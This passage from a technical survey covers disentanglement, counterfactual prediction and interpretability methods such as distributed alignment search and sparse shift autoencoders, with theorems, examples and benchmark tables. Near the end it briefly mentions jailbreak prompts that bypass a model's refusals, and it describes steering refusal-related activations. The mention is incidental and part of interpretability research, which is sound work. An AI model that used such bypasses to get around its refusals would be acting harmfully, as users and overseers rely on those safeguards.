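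The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. When they chose the settings with the best score on one data set and applied them to another, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model in only 59.3% of trials. When they also switched to a different measure, the figure fell to 54.9%.

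These networks were small, so their scores provide little evidence about current ones. Still, models trained with the same loss on the same data ended up with different factors depending on the random seed. This is consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it, since training could have favoured the true axes anyway.

Later work asked why VAEs had succeeded at all. Simon and colleagues attribute it to a detail of the encoder, which adds separate noise to each number. This favours representations in which different numbers change the image in orthogonal directions:

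(∂g/∂zᵢ)·(∂g/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j

Replacing the noise with a more flexible kind, while keeping the pressure towards independence, reduced one measure of disentanglement from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of rendered objects.

They also proved that this orthogonality, with a technical condition on how factors interact, makes the factors identifiable if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian, or if every combination of their values is possible. They tested this with 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that learn a probability distribution. Flows trained with an orthogonality penalty often recovered the factors almost perfectly. Those trained without it fitted the data just as well but did not recover the factors.

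Simon and colleagues' proof is compatible with the impossibility result because its new assumptions exclude the rival models, though they present it as a challenge to that result. In their example of a ball on a field, Cartesian coordinates satisfy the orthogonality condition, and so do distance and angle. The theorem's choice between them therefore depends on which pair can take every combination of values. On a rectangular field, only the Cartesian coordinates can, so the theorem selects them. On a fan-shaped field, it would select distance and angle instead. The artificial data for the flows were designed to satisfy the assumptions, whereas in real images, moving an object and panning the camera change many of the same pixels.

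### Time, sparsity and causal structure as extra assumptions

Factual data often come in sequences, which carry more information than separate images. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a network trained to predict its own representation of one observation from its representation of another, such as the previous frame. One version, LeJEPA, also pushes the representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) analyses a world with N Gaussian factors, each of which has correlation ρ with its own value one step later. The prediction loss cannot fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and reaches this value only if the representation is a rotation or reflection of the true factors. Nonlinear mixtures have a higher loss because they change more from one step to the next.

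In such a world, ordinary sequences are enough to give every factor a constant direction at right angles to the others, but not to identify which directions belong to the factors. *DSReg* (2026) calls this linear identifiability and distinguishes it from the stronger result of recovering each factor individually. Even linear identifiability depends on the Gaussian assumption. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) considers an arm with two joints, whose positions form a torus, and concludes that the distribution imposed on the representation should match the geometry of the true factors.

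Another possible assumption is sparsity, which roughly means that each factor affects only some of the measured variables. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that such a condition can remove the rotation ambiguity even for Gaussian factors.

Assuming a form for the causal structure narrows the possible factors but does not determine them. Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, assume that each factor equals some function of its causes plus independent noise, as in the equation for altitude and temperature, T = 15 − 6.5A + ε. They prove that this assumption fixes the scale of any factor that has causes, up to a change of units, so a representation could store temperature in Fahrenheit but not its cube. The assumption does not rule out mixtures of factors. A network could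 store A and ε instead of A and T, because two independent factors with no causal link satisfy the assumption trivially. Ong and colleagues report that their training tended to find the true structure anyway, but their theory does not guarantee it.

### What would have happened in one event

Even if we knew the true factors and an action's average effect, factual data alone would not be enough to determine the action's effect in one particular event.

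*Counterfactual World Models* shows this with a hidden disturbance U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and two actions, a and a′. The outcome of the first action is Y(a) = U. The outcome of the second could follow either of two mechanisms:

| | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome under a′ | Y(a′) = U | Y(a′) = 1 − U |
| Distribution of outcomes under each action | Uniform | Uniform |
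| Average effect of switching from a to a′ | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual under a′ after observing 0.2 under a | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both mechanisms produce the same factual data and the same results in a randomised experiment. These data therefore do not determine the coupling, the rule that matches each outcome under action a with the outcome the other action would have produced in the same event. Paired data would supply the coupling by recording both outcomes.

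More powerful models do not solve the problem. Suppose a generative model fits the outcomes of both actions perfectly and can be run backwards to infer the noise U behind an observed outcome. Reusing that noise under the other action gives a counterfactual answer, but replacing U by 1 − U for action a′ alone changes that answer from 0.2 to 0.8 without changing any factual prediction. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that the noise in any such model can be relabelled separately for each action in this way.

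This argument resembles the one about rotation, since both rely on a transformation that leaves a distribution unchanged. But the two gaps are separate, because here the counterfactual remains unknown even though the outcome is a single observed number with nothing to disentangle.

### Counterfactuals without counterfactual data

The way out in *Counterfactual World Models* is an assumption about physics. If the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, changing the action shifts the outcome by nearly the same amount whatever the disturbance was. An ordinary model can learn the average shift from factual data. Let μ(a) be its predicted outcome for action a in the current state, and let y be the outcome that actually followed. The estimate for another action is

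ŷ(a′) = y + μ(a′) − μ(a)

For the boat that drifted 3 metres with its motor off, the model predicts an average of 1 metre with the motor off and 3 metres with it on. The estimate for this boat with the motor on is therefore 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 metres, the same answer that abduction, action and prediction gave. The difference between the observed and predicted outcome, called the residual, contains the effect of the current, and the formula adds the residual to the prediction for the new action.

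The formula is exact when the effects of the action and the disturbance add. Otherwise its error depends on their interaction, which is how much the effect of changing the action varies with the disturbance. Over a short time h, separate smooth forces each change the state by an amount proportional to h. They interact only because each slightly changes the state in which the other acts, so the interaction is of order h². For a boat in a current whose smallest eddies were 5 boat lengths across, the formula with exact average predictions had 8% of the error of an ideal prediction that ignores the outcome. When the smallest eddies were 1.25 boat lengths across, this rose to 49%, because different headings took the boat into noticeably different currents.

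Factual data cannot confirm that the interaction is small. In the example with U, the formula always returns the observed outcome, which is right under mechanism 1 and wrong under mechanism 2. The formula also requires the predicted difference between actions to be causal. It would not be causal if the data came from skippers who felt the current and steered against it.

The experiments used rendered simulators, in which each movement had a hidden disturbance such as an offset in a motor's target position. Frozen encoders, already trained for other purposes, converted the images into representations. A new network learned from about 8,000 factual episodes per simulator to predict the next representation. For evaluation only, the simulator replayed each event with three other actions and the same disturbance. A separate readout, trained on factual images with known physical states, converted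 representations into quantities such as joint angles, and the correction used these quantities.

On four simulators (a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm and a moving glass of liquid), the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes was as follows:

| Prediction | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Trained network, ignoring the observed outcome | 38–46% |
| Exact simulator, ignoring the observed outcome | 49–51% |
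| Observed outcome, copied unchanged | 7–44% |
| Trained network with the correction | 86–96% |

The comparison with the exact simulator is the most informative because the simulator had the full physical state and lacked only the disturbance that occurred. A better factual model therefore could not have closed the gap. Using the outcome from a different disturbance reduced the score to 6% or less, which confirms that the gain came from the particular event. Scores for an underwater vehicle reached 90–94% only with sixteen times more factual data.

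The correction failed where the theory predicts. In a task where a pusher may or may not touch a block, a small disturbance can decide whether there is contact. Even with exact average predictions, the corrected estimates of the block's velocity explained between −44% and 6% of the variance, against 20–39% for predictions that ignored the outcome. (A negative value means larger errors than always guessing the average.)

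The formula also fails when a disturbance scales the command. Suppose a worn motor delivers 80% of each command, while motors on average deliver 100%. A command of 10 moves the system by 8, so the residual is −2. For a command of −10, the formula adds this residual to the average prediction of −10 and gives −12, but the system actually moves by −8. The correction therefore doubles the error from 2 to 4. With a fault of this type in the simulated hand, the formula explained about −12% of the variance, compared with 41–42% for the uncorrected network.

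### Why correct answers do not show disentanglement

The rise from 38–46% to 86–96% happened without any change to the representation. The encoder was frozen, both conditions used the same predictor, and the correction added only arithmetic. Accurate counterfactuals can therefore be obtained from a network that has never trained on counterfactual data, and the improvement does not show whether the network's factors are separate.

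The correction can also work directly on the representation, without the physical readout, where it explained 73–94% of the variance on the same four simulators. This is no better as evidence. If an invertible matrix M mixes all the coordinates, so that each representation z becomes Mz, the corrected estimate becomes

Mz + Mμ(a′) − Mμ(a) = M(z + μ(a′) − μ(a))

If an invertible map M is applied to the representation, a readout that first undoes M gives exactly the same answers. A representation rotated by 45 degrees, or sheared until no two factors are orthogonal, would therefore score just as well.

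The effects of the action and the disturbance need not be additive in the representation as a whole. *Counterfactual World Models* gives the example of a network that stores a position x as the pair (x, Kx²), where K is a constant. If the effects add in x, the correction gives exactly the right position, but its error in the second coordinate is proportional to K and can be arbitrarily large. A test that reads only the position would not detect this error.

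## What counterfactual pairs can determine

Suppose two factors, z₁ and z₂, determine two measurements:

x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂
x₂ = z₁ + z₂

In matrix form this is x = A·z, where the columns of A are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Raising z₁ by one unit moves x by (2, 1), and raising z₂ by one unit moves x by (1, 1). These directions are only about 18 degrees apart.

Now take many counterfactual pairs in which one factor changes and the other stays fixed, with no labels for which factor changed or by how much. The difference between the two members of a pair always lies on one of two lines through the origin, along (2, 1) or along (1, 1). The lines are enough to recover both factors. A readout for z₁ has to ignore movement along (1, 1), and a readout for z₂ has to ignore movement along (2, 1), which gives

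x₁ − x₂ = z₁
2x₂ − x₁ = z₂

The pairs don't determine the factors' order or scale, but both ambiguities are harmless. The small angle would make the readouts less precise if the measurements were noisy, but it doesn't prevent recovery of the factors.

If both factors always change by the same amount, every difference is a multiple of (3, 2). The true directions add up to (3, 2), but so do (3, 0) and (0, 2), which means we can't identify the true directions from such pairs, however many we have.

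Editing one factor can also change x through other factors that it causally affects. Suppose z₂ = 0.5z₁ + ε₂, so that raising z₁ by one unit also raises z₂ by half a unit. This edit moves x by (2, 1) + 0.5·(1, 1) = (2.5, 1.5). The extra (0.5, 0.5) is a causal effect of z₁ through z₂, though someone who expected (2, 1) might conclude that the edit had contaminated z₂.

The lines in the data now run along (2.5, 1.5) and (1, 1). A learner that takes them as its axes still gets z₁ from x₁ − x₂, but its other readout is

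2.5x₂ − 1.5x₁ = z₂ − 0.5z₁ = ε₂

It has recovered the noise in z₂ instead of z₂ itself.

### Pairs that change only a few factors

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, extend the linear case to observations x = g(z) with an unknown nonlinear g. They assume that different factor values never give the same observation, that g is analytic (a strong form of smoothness), and that the factors are continuous and can take every combination of values. The same unknown shifts δ₁, …, δₘ act on every example. The learner looks for an encoder f and guessed shifts δ′ₖ that satisfy

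f(x̃ₖ) = f(x) + δ′ₖ

where x̃ₖ is the observation after shift k. With a further technical condition, what f recovers depends on the shifts:

| Shifts in the data | What the encoder recovers |
|---|---|
| Together they span every direction | The factors up to an affine map, which may mix them |
| Each changes one factor, and the guesses do too | Each factor, up to order, scale and offset |
| Each changes one of several separate groups | Each group, with its factors possibly mixed |
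| The groups overlap | The smallest overlaps between groups |

In a scene with several balls, shifts that always change both coordinates of a ball can separate the balls from one another, but not a ball's horizontal position from its vertical position.

The equation requires each shift to have the same effect on the representation wherever it starts, so the loss penalizes directions that vary. The theorem shows that, under the assumptions, the constant directions belong to the true factors and not to some other set that fits equally well.

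*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) does not assume fixed shifts. In its model, the two images in a pair share some factors, and the remaining k factors take new random values in the second image. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that g is smooth with a smooth inverse, and that the learner knows k. It also requires each factor to have some chance of being the only one shared within both of two randomly chosen pairs. With three factors and one change per pair, if one pair shares factors 1 and 2 and another shares factors 1 and 3, together they isolate factor 1. If factors 1 and 2 always changed together, no two pairs could isolate either.

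Under these assumptions, any model of the same form that matches the distribution of pairs recovers the same factors, though possibly in a different order and with each transformed by a one-to-one function, such as the logarithm. The pairs therefore remove the ambiguity behind the impossibility theorem for single images.

The training method is a variational autoencoder that encodes both images, treats the coordinates that differ least as shared, and replaces each shared coordinate's two values with their average. The researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs, using this method and close variants, and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. The adaptive methods, which infer the shared coordinates for each pair, consistently scored higher on disentanglement, and scores were better when fewer factors changed. The researchers could also pick good models without labels by using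 reconstruction error. However, averaging itself forces the network to keep unchanged factors in the shared coordinates. Because the experiment changed the training objective along with the data, it cannot show that pairs alone would have had this effect.

### Separating what changes from what stays

Some factors may never change within any pair. In the linear case without a causal link, if the pairs change only z₁, the learner sees the direction (2, 1) and so can edit z₁. But it cannot read z₁, because that requires ignoring changes along (1, 1), a direction it has never seen. It can read z₂, because 2x₂ − x₁ stays the same within every pair. Pairs that change only one of two factors therefore show how to edit that factor and how to read the other.

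von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a nonlinear version. They divide the factors into content, which both members of a pair share, and style, which may change. Content may cause style, and factors may depend on one another within each block. An augmented image, such as a recoloured photograph, then amounts to a counterfactual: the noise keeps its original values while an intervention alters the style.

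The theorem assumes that the factors produce the image through a smooth function with a smooth inverse, that the factors' joint density is positive almost everywhere, and that every style factor has some chance of changing between the two images in a pair. The encoder must have as many outputs as there are content factors, give both images in a pair the same output, and spread its outputs as evenly as possible. Contrastive training approximates the last requirement, which prevents the encoder from giving every image the same output. Under these conditions, the encoder's output is an invertible function of the content alone.

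That function can be any invertible function, including the mixtures in the impossibility theorem. The individual content factors may therefore stay entangled, and none of them has to have a constant direction.

In a simulation with five content and five style factors, a regression on the encoder's output explained at least 98% of the variance in content. It explained 7% of the variance in style when all factors were independent, but 80% when the content factors depended on each other, the style factors depended on each other, and content also caused style. Some of that increase would occur even if the encoder kept only content, because the regression can predict style from content when content causes style. But the regression explained 37% of the variance in style even when the only dependence was among the content factors and among the style factors. Content cannot predict style in that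 case, so the encoder must have kept some style information.

### Pairs before and after an intervention

To tell z₂ from its noise ε₂, the learner needs perfect interventions, which Komanduri and colleagues define as those that cut a variable off from its causes, though the new value may still be random. If a perfect intervention sets z₂ to 1, the rival coordinate z₂ − 0.5z₁ becomes 1 when z₁ is 0 and −1 when z₁ is 4. Over many such interventions, the new value of z₂ is independent of z₁, but the new value of the rival coordinate is not. An intervention that only added 1 to z₂ would raise both coordinates by 1, so it could not distinguish them.

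Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, use this difference to identify causal variables together with the graph of causes between them. Their theorem covers pairs of observations before and after an intervention that nobody has labelled. It makes these assumptions:

- The variables and their noise terms are real numbers, and smooth invertible functions turn noise into variables and variables into observations.
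- Each intervention is perfect, random and aimed at a single variable, and every variable is sometimes the target.
- All other noise terms keep their values within a pair.
- The graph shows every independence in the data, with none arising from effects that happen to cancel.

If two models satisfy the assumptions and give the same distribution of pairs, they can differ only in the order and scale of their variables, and the change of scale may be nonlinear.

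The proof first groups the pairs by which variable changed, since each kind of intervention leaves the pairs on a different surface. Any rival model must group them the same way. Within each group, the target variable's value after the intervention is independent of everything before it, in both models. If we express the target's coordinate in each model as a percentile, the function from the original coordinate to the rival's must map a uniform distribution to a uniform distribution, whatever values the other variables take. The only smooth functions that do this are p and 1 − p, and no function can change continuously from one to the other as another variable changes. The rival's coordinate therefore depends on only one of the original variables.

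Brehmer and colleagues first trained a model with an explicit causal graph, but training could get stuck on a wrong graph. Their preferred method encodes each observation as noise values, because an intervention on one variable changes exactly one noise value. Other networks learn to turn the noise values into causal variables, so they contain the graph implicitly. The table gives disentanglement scores, where 1 means that each coordinate captures at most one factor.

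| Data | Implicit causal model | Pair-trained autoencoder that assumes independent factors | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated variables | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Rendered objects and lights | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Robot arm with linked lights | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The autoencoder that assumed independent factors still identified the intervention's target in 96–100% of cases. This fits the linear example, in which a learner that has found z₁ and ε₂ can distinguish the two kinds of edit even if it has not found z₂.

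The robot-arm images also show the difference between (2, 1) and (2.5, 1.5). When the researchers varied the learned variable for the arm and held the others fixed, only the arm moved in the reconstructed images. When they intervened on the same variable and computed the effects, the arm could switch on a light, which could affect other lights.

### Interventions without pairs

Paired examples are not always necessary. In the linear case, suppose someone holds z₁ at 3 and records many unpaired observations as z₂ varies. They all lie on the line (6, 3) + z₂·(1, 1). A non-constant linear readout that has the same value everywhere on this line doesn't change in the direction (1, 1), so it must be a multiple of x₁ − x₂ plus a constant. Since x₁ − x₂ equals z₁, the learner has found z₁ up to scale and an added constant.

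*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for observations that are polynomial functions of the factors. The proof assumes that different factor values always give different observations, and that the factors the intervention doesn't fix can vary freely over some region. The learner must use a polynomial of the same degree and keep one coordinate constant on the intervention data.

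The polynomial form removes every ambiguity except an affine one. For example, with a single factor z and quadratic functions, the learned coordinate ẑ and its square ẑ² must both be at most quadratic in z. If ẑ contained z², ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ must be linear in z. The constant coordinate then identifies the fixed factor, as on the line above. For other smooth functions, the method recovers the factor only approximately and needs data with the factor fixed at many different values.

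The same proof covers ordinary images selected because they share a background colour. The theorem therefore relies on knowing that one factor is constant within a group, and an intervention is only one way to obtain such a group.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, do without the polynomial. For two causal variables, they need ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable, plus a condition that rules out finely tuned coincidences. For more variables, they need two different perfect interventions on each, and the learner must know which two datasets have the same target. These are pairs of datasets, in which no single observation has a counterpart.

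Counterfactual data are sufficient for recovering causal factors but not necessary. They make recovery easier because each pair shows directly what changed. Unpaired interventions, however, do not determine what would have happened in a particular event.

### What fails without each assumption

**Invertible data generation.** If the linear example had a third factor, with direction (1, 0), single-factor pairs would reveal three lines. But (2, 1) = (1, 1) + (1, 0), so raising z₁ would give the same observation as raising both other factors by the same amount. The learner would know how to edit every factor but couldn't determine any factor's value from an observation. Images can also lose information, for example when one object hides another. When von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues trained an encoder on small random crops, it scored 0.14 at recognising the object's class, compared with 1.00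 when they instead moved the object and spotlight in the renderer. Cropping doesn't change an object's class, but a small crop may miss the object.

**Interventions on every factor.** Some variables cannot be changed, or cannot be changed safely. In the linear example with a causal link, pairs that change only the effect z₂ identify its cause z₁, because x₁ − x₂ stays constant. Pairs that change only z₁ identify ε₂ but not z₂, because ε₂ stays constant. Brehmer and colleagues expect partial recovery when some interventions are missing. They think the requirement that interventions be perfect is probably the least realistic one, because real interventions often shift a variable without cutting it off from its causes.

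The method also depended on continuous variables. It worked when the lights in the robot-arm images varied in brightness, but less well when they were either on or off. The theorem doesn't cover binary factors, such as a color that is either red or blue.

**Sparse changes.** If both factors in the linear example change by unrelated amounts in every pair, the differences fill the plane and no lines stand out. Wrong information about sparsity also hurts performance. One method did worse when Locatello and colleagues gave it information about only one changed factor per pair, although others might have changed too. Consecutive video frames pose a similar problem, since several things may change between them.

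The theorems assume that training reaches the optimum, where the model fits the data exactly, and they give no guarantee for a model that only comes close. Brehmer and colleagues' method became worse at finding both the variables and the graph when there were more than about ten variables. von Kügelgen and colleagues trained a separate model for each possible combination of graph and assignment of interventions in a two-variable system. The model with the correct combination fitted new data best in most cases, but not all.

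The theorems also restrict the learner, for example by giving it one coordinate per factor or requiring most coordinates to stay fixed within a pair. A network trained only to predict counterfactuals has no such restriction, so it need not separate the factors even when the pairs determine them. In the linear example, it could store x unchanged and predict every edit perfectly while the factors' directions remained 18 degrees apart.

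### Learned maps on frozen language models

Two methods from 2025 apply these restrictions to a separate map and leave the network unchanged. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) takes two texts that differ in several unknown concepts and subtracts one's final-layer representation from the other's. A linear encoder turns the difference into a list of concept changes, and a linear decoder reconstructs the difference from that list. Training limits the total size of the changes, as a practical substitute for limiting their number.

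Sparsity selects the right axes because describing the same difference with the wrong ones usually requires changes along more axes. In the linear example, the difference (2, 1) is one unit along the first true axis and zero along the second. If the axes are (3, 2) and (1, 0) instead, the same difference is half a unit along each.

The proof assumes that the network represents concepts linearly and that the directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together change all the others. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously and not in fixed proportion to one another. Under these conditions, a single pair may change all concepts but one, and the concepts may be correlated. If the map has one coordinate per varying concept, it recovers each concept's changes up to order and scale.

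The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The scores below are for Gemma and measure how well the learned coordinates correlate with labelled concepts. They are compared with the scores of GemmaScope, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on single representations, and of a linear probe that had access to the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
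| English to French only | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The test with two correlated concepts provides the best evidence for the method, because correlation causes errors in the alternative methods. The English-to-French score is a very weak test of separation, because only one concept varies. The method had no clear advantage over GemmaScope on refusal.

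The experiments also departed from the theory by using as many coordinates as the network's representation has dimensions. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of coordinates beyond the number of varying concepts, the correlation scores fell substantially but steering became more accurate. Accurate steering therefore does not reliably show that the map has identified the concepts.

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) start from a model's behaviour and need no ready-made counterfactual pairs. In their main example, a language model judges from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants its answer depends on gender. This gives four classes of behaviour: high-paid occupations, low-paid occupations, men in mid-paid occupations, and women in mid-paid occupations.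 Moving between the last two classes requires changing only gender.

The method trains a small layer on top of the frozen model to predict the class of behaviour. It also uses a loss term to find examples from two classes whose representations in this layer differ in one coordinate, so it in effect searches for its own counterfactual pairs. The proof assumes that the log-odds of the classes are linear in the concepts, and that for each concept there are two classes where moving from one to the other requires changing only that concept.

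On real biographies with simulated behaviour, the small layer on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.86 for disentanglement. A baseline trained on reconstruction and prediction, without the extra term, scored 0.05, although it retained most of the information about both factors. The two best features from existing sparse autoencoders, chosen using the true labels, scored 0.76. These results show that the extra term works when its assumptions hold, as the simulation guaranteed.

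For real refusals, there were no ground-truth factors to compare the learned coordinates with. The coordinates lined up with differences between harmful, harmless and merely harmful-looking prompts, and Goyal and colleagues interpret them as harmfulness and topic. But the loss rewards this alignment, so it is weak evidence that the model itself uses those two factors.

### Separate in the map, mixed in the network

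A map can separate factors that the network does not. Recall the network that stores colour s along u when an object moves right and along w when it moves left, with the direction of travel t along v. The linear map

h → ((u + w)·h, v·h) = (s, t)

gives each factor its own coordinate and would get a perfect disentanglement score. But colour still has no constant direction in the network.

Even when every factor has a constant direction, the map's score does not depend on the angles between those directions. Like the readout of a sheared representation, the map can undo any invertible mixing, so the score is the same whether the directions are 18 or 90 degrees apart. Goyal and colleagues introduce their method because they expect language models' activations to entangle concepts.

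A sparse shift autoencoder provides a partial check, because it has to reconstruct differences in the network's own space. With only two coordinates, it could not reconstruct colour changes along both u and w as well as changes in travel, so the problem would show up as reconstruction error. But if it had as many coordinates as the network has dimensions, it could use one for colour in objects moving right and another for colour in objects moving left.

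Neither method trained the language model on counterfactuals. The pairs trained the map, so its success cannot show that counterfactual training reorganises a network.

The decoder of a sparse shift autoencoder at least gives a candidate direction for each concept in the network's representation space, which researchers can test by editing the network. Joshi and colleagues added the gender direction to Gemma's final layer while the model continued prompts about male-dominated professions. Female pronouns became dominant at a lower steering strength than with GemmaScope's direction. This is evidence that the direction affects pronoun choice, but the test, like the edit that turned "king" into "queen", covered only the final layer.

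## Tests of whether the network uses the structure

A network can hold a decodable copy of a factor that has no effect on its output. Suppose it stores an object's colour twice:

h = s·u + t·v + s·w

where s is the colour, t is the direction of travel, and u, v and w are at right angles. If the later layers read colour only along u, a probe along w still predicts it perfectly, because w·h = s. But swapping the component along w between a red object and a blue one changes nothing in the output. To tell the two copies apart, researchers have to edit the activations.

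### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use Pearl's three levels to match claims about a network's internals to the evidence for them. Their example is again a language model's refusals, which a user can sometimes bypass with a prompt called a jailbreak.

| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
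| Intervention | Editing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Edits here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the edits will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one jailbroken prompt, a certain edit would have caused a refusal | The edit would have worked in that run | The edit would work on other prompts |

Researchers often describe evidence from one level in the language of a higher one. For example, a sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Accurate reconstruction is evidence of association, and a different set of features might reconstruct the activations equally well. A written label that predicts when a feature will be active is also evidence of association, even if it seems to describe what the feature does.

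A researcher can run the same network twice on the same prompt, with and without an edit, and observe both outcomes, which is impossible with a patient. It is harder to show that the edit changed only one factor.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the most widely used method for finding such edits. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the subspace in which a network stores a variable, and it judges each candidate by what happens when the subspace is swapped between two inputs. It works as follows:

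1. Write a causal model of the task. If the network has to determine whether s and t have the same sign, the model has the variables s and t and the output "same" or "different".
2. Choose a layer of the network and the number of dimensions, k, to assign to the variable.
3. Multiply the layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates them into new coordinates. The first k coordinates are the candidate subspace.
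4. Make an interchange intervention on those k coordinates: replace the base's values with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with the causal model's output when the same variable takes its value from the source. Adjust R to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights alone.
6. After training R on many pairs, test it on new ones. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

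In symbols, the edited state is

ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)·R·h(base) + D·R·h(source)]

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the first k coordinates and zeros elsewhere. A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions the variable needs.

With the base (+1, +1) and the source (−1, −1), swapping colour and swapping travel both give "different", so this pair cannot show which subspace holds which factor. With the source (−1, +1), swapping colour gives "different" and swapping travel gives "same", so the outputs distinguish the two swaps.

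An orthogonal matrix also assumes that the factors' directions are at right angles. In the earlier example h = s·u + t·(u + v)/√2, they are 45 degrees apart. Let the base be a red object moving right and the source a red object moving left. Swapping colour should change nothing, because both objects are red. But travel also moves the state along u, so the source lies 1.41 lower along u, and swapping that component changes s from 1 to −0.41. Swapping along u − v, which reads colour correctly, can turn an object moving left into one moving right. An orthogonal swap reads and edits along the same direction, and no single direction does both exactly here. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) writes the method with any invertible matrix, which solves this problem. A low score from the orthogonal version therefore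 does not rule out constant directions. Any subspaces it finds are at right angles because the method requires it, so the evidence is the accuracy of the swaps.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives four items, w, x, y and z, and determines whether "w = x" and "y = z" are both true or both false. They found subspaces for "w = x" and "y = z" with 100% accuracy. They also reached 100% on a language model that determines whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by a single word. The variable there was whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal".

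These two perfect scores mean different things. In the language model, the subspace for entailment split further into a part for each word's identity. Swapping both identities also swaps the relation between the words, so the score would be perfect even if the network had not yet computed that relation. In the equality network, the subspaces did not split into representations of the individual items.

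### Changing one attribute and sparing the others

A swap that changes the intended factor may also change others. In the same-sign task, swapping the whole state always transfers the colour, but it also transfers the direction of travel. A test of separability therefore needs to check that an edit changes the target factor and nothing else.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built both requirements into *RAVEL*, a benchmark of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Suppose a method proposes a subspace for a city's continent. The researcher swaps it from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris. If the prompt asks for the continent, the language model should now answer "Asia". If it asks what people in Paris speak, the answer should still be "French". The benchmark defines

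Cause = share of edits that give the target attribute the source's value
Iso = share of edits that leave another attribute at the base's value
Score = ½(Cause + Iso)

By this formula, an edit that does nothing scores roughly 50%, because it spares every other attribute on prompts that the model answers correctly. The published scores for Llama2-7B look modest next to that figure:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
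|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained on both requirements | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Ordinary DAS trains only on the first requirement. Huang and colleagues added a loss term for leaving other attributes unchanged, which accounts for the gain in the last row. The probe's score fits the example of the two copies of colour, in which a subspace that predicts an attribute well can still be a poor place to edit it.

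All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but they could separate language from continent. The failures are not necessarily a defect in the network. If it infers the language from the country, an edit from France to Japan should change the language as well, just as sending a balloon up changes the air temperature around it. Under Iso, this causal effect counts as a failure. Country and continent pose another problem. Moving Paris to Japan without moving it to Asia would require the network to represent a city in both Japan and Europe, which is impossible.

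Later results come from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes *RAVEL*'s cities and several other tasks. DAS was consistently the best of its original methods, which is unsurprising because only DAS learned its features from the causal model. Features from sparse autoencoders generally did no better than plain neurons. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, then reported entries from other researchers. The table gives accuracies for Llama-3.1 8B at the best layer:

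| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole state | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| DAS | 83% | 64% | 70% |
| DAS with a simple nonlinearity | 89% | 79% | 79% |

These gains may not mean that researchers have found better directions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by local regions instead of a single set of directions for the whole space. On *RAVEL*, this method beat principal components and sparse autoencoders by 3 to 16 points. Using only the centres of the regions, without directions within them, still gave 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country. Much of the information about a city's attributes therefore seems to lie in which region its activation falls in. A network can use an attribute stored this way without giving it a constant direction.

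### Finding a subspace without curated pairs

DAS needs the right answer for every swap, so researchers must write an algorithm for the task before they study the network. The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) needs only a list of possible answers for each prompt and a rule for which answer a swap should produce.

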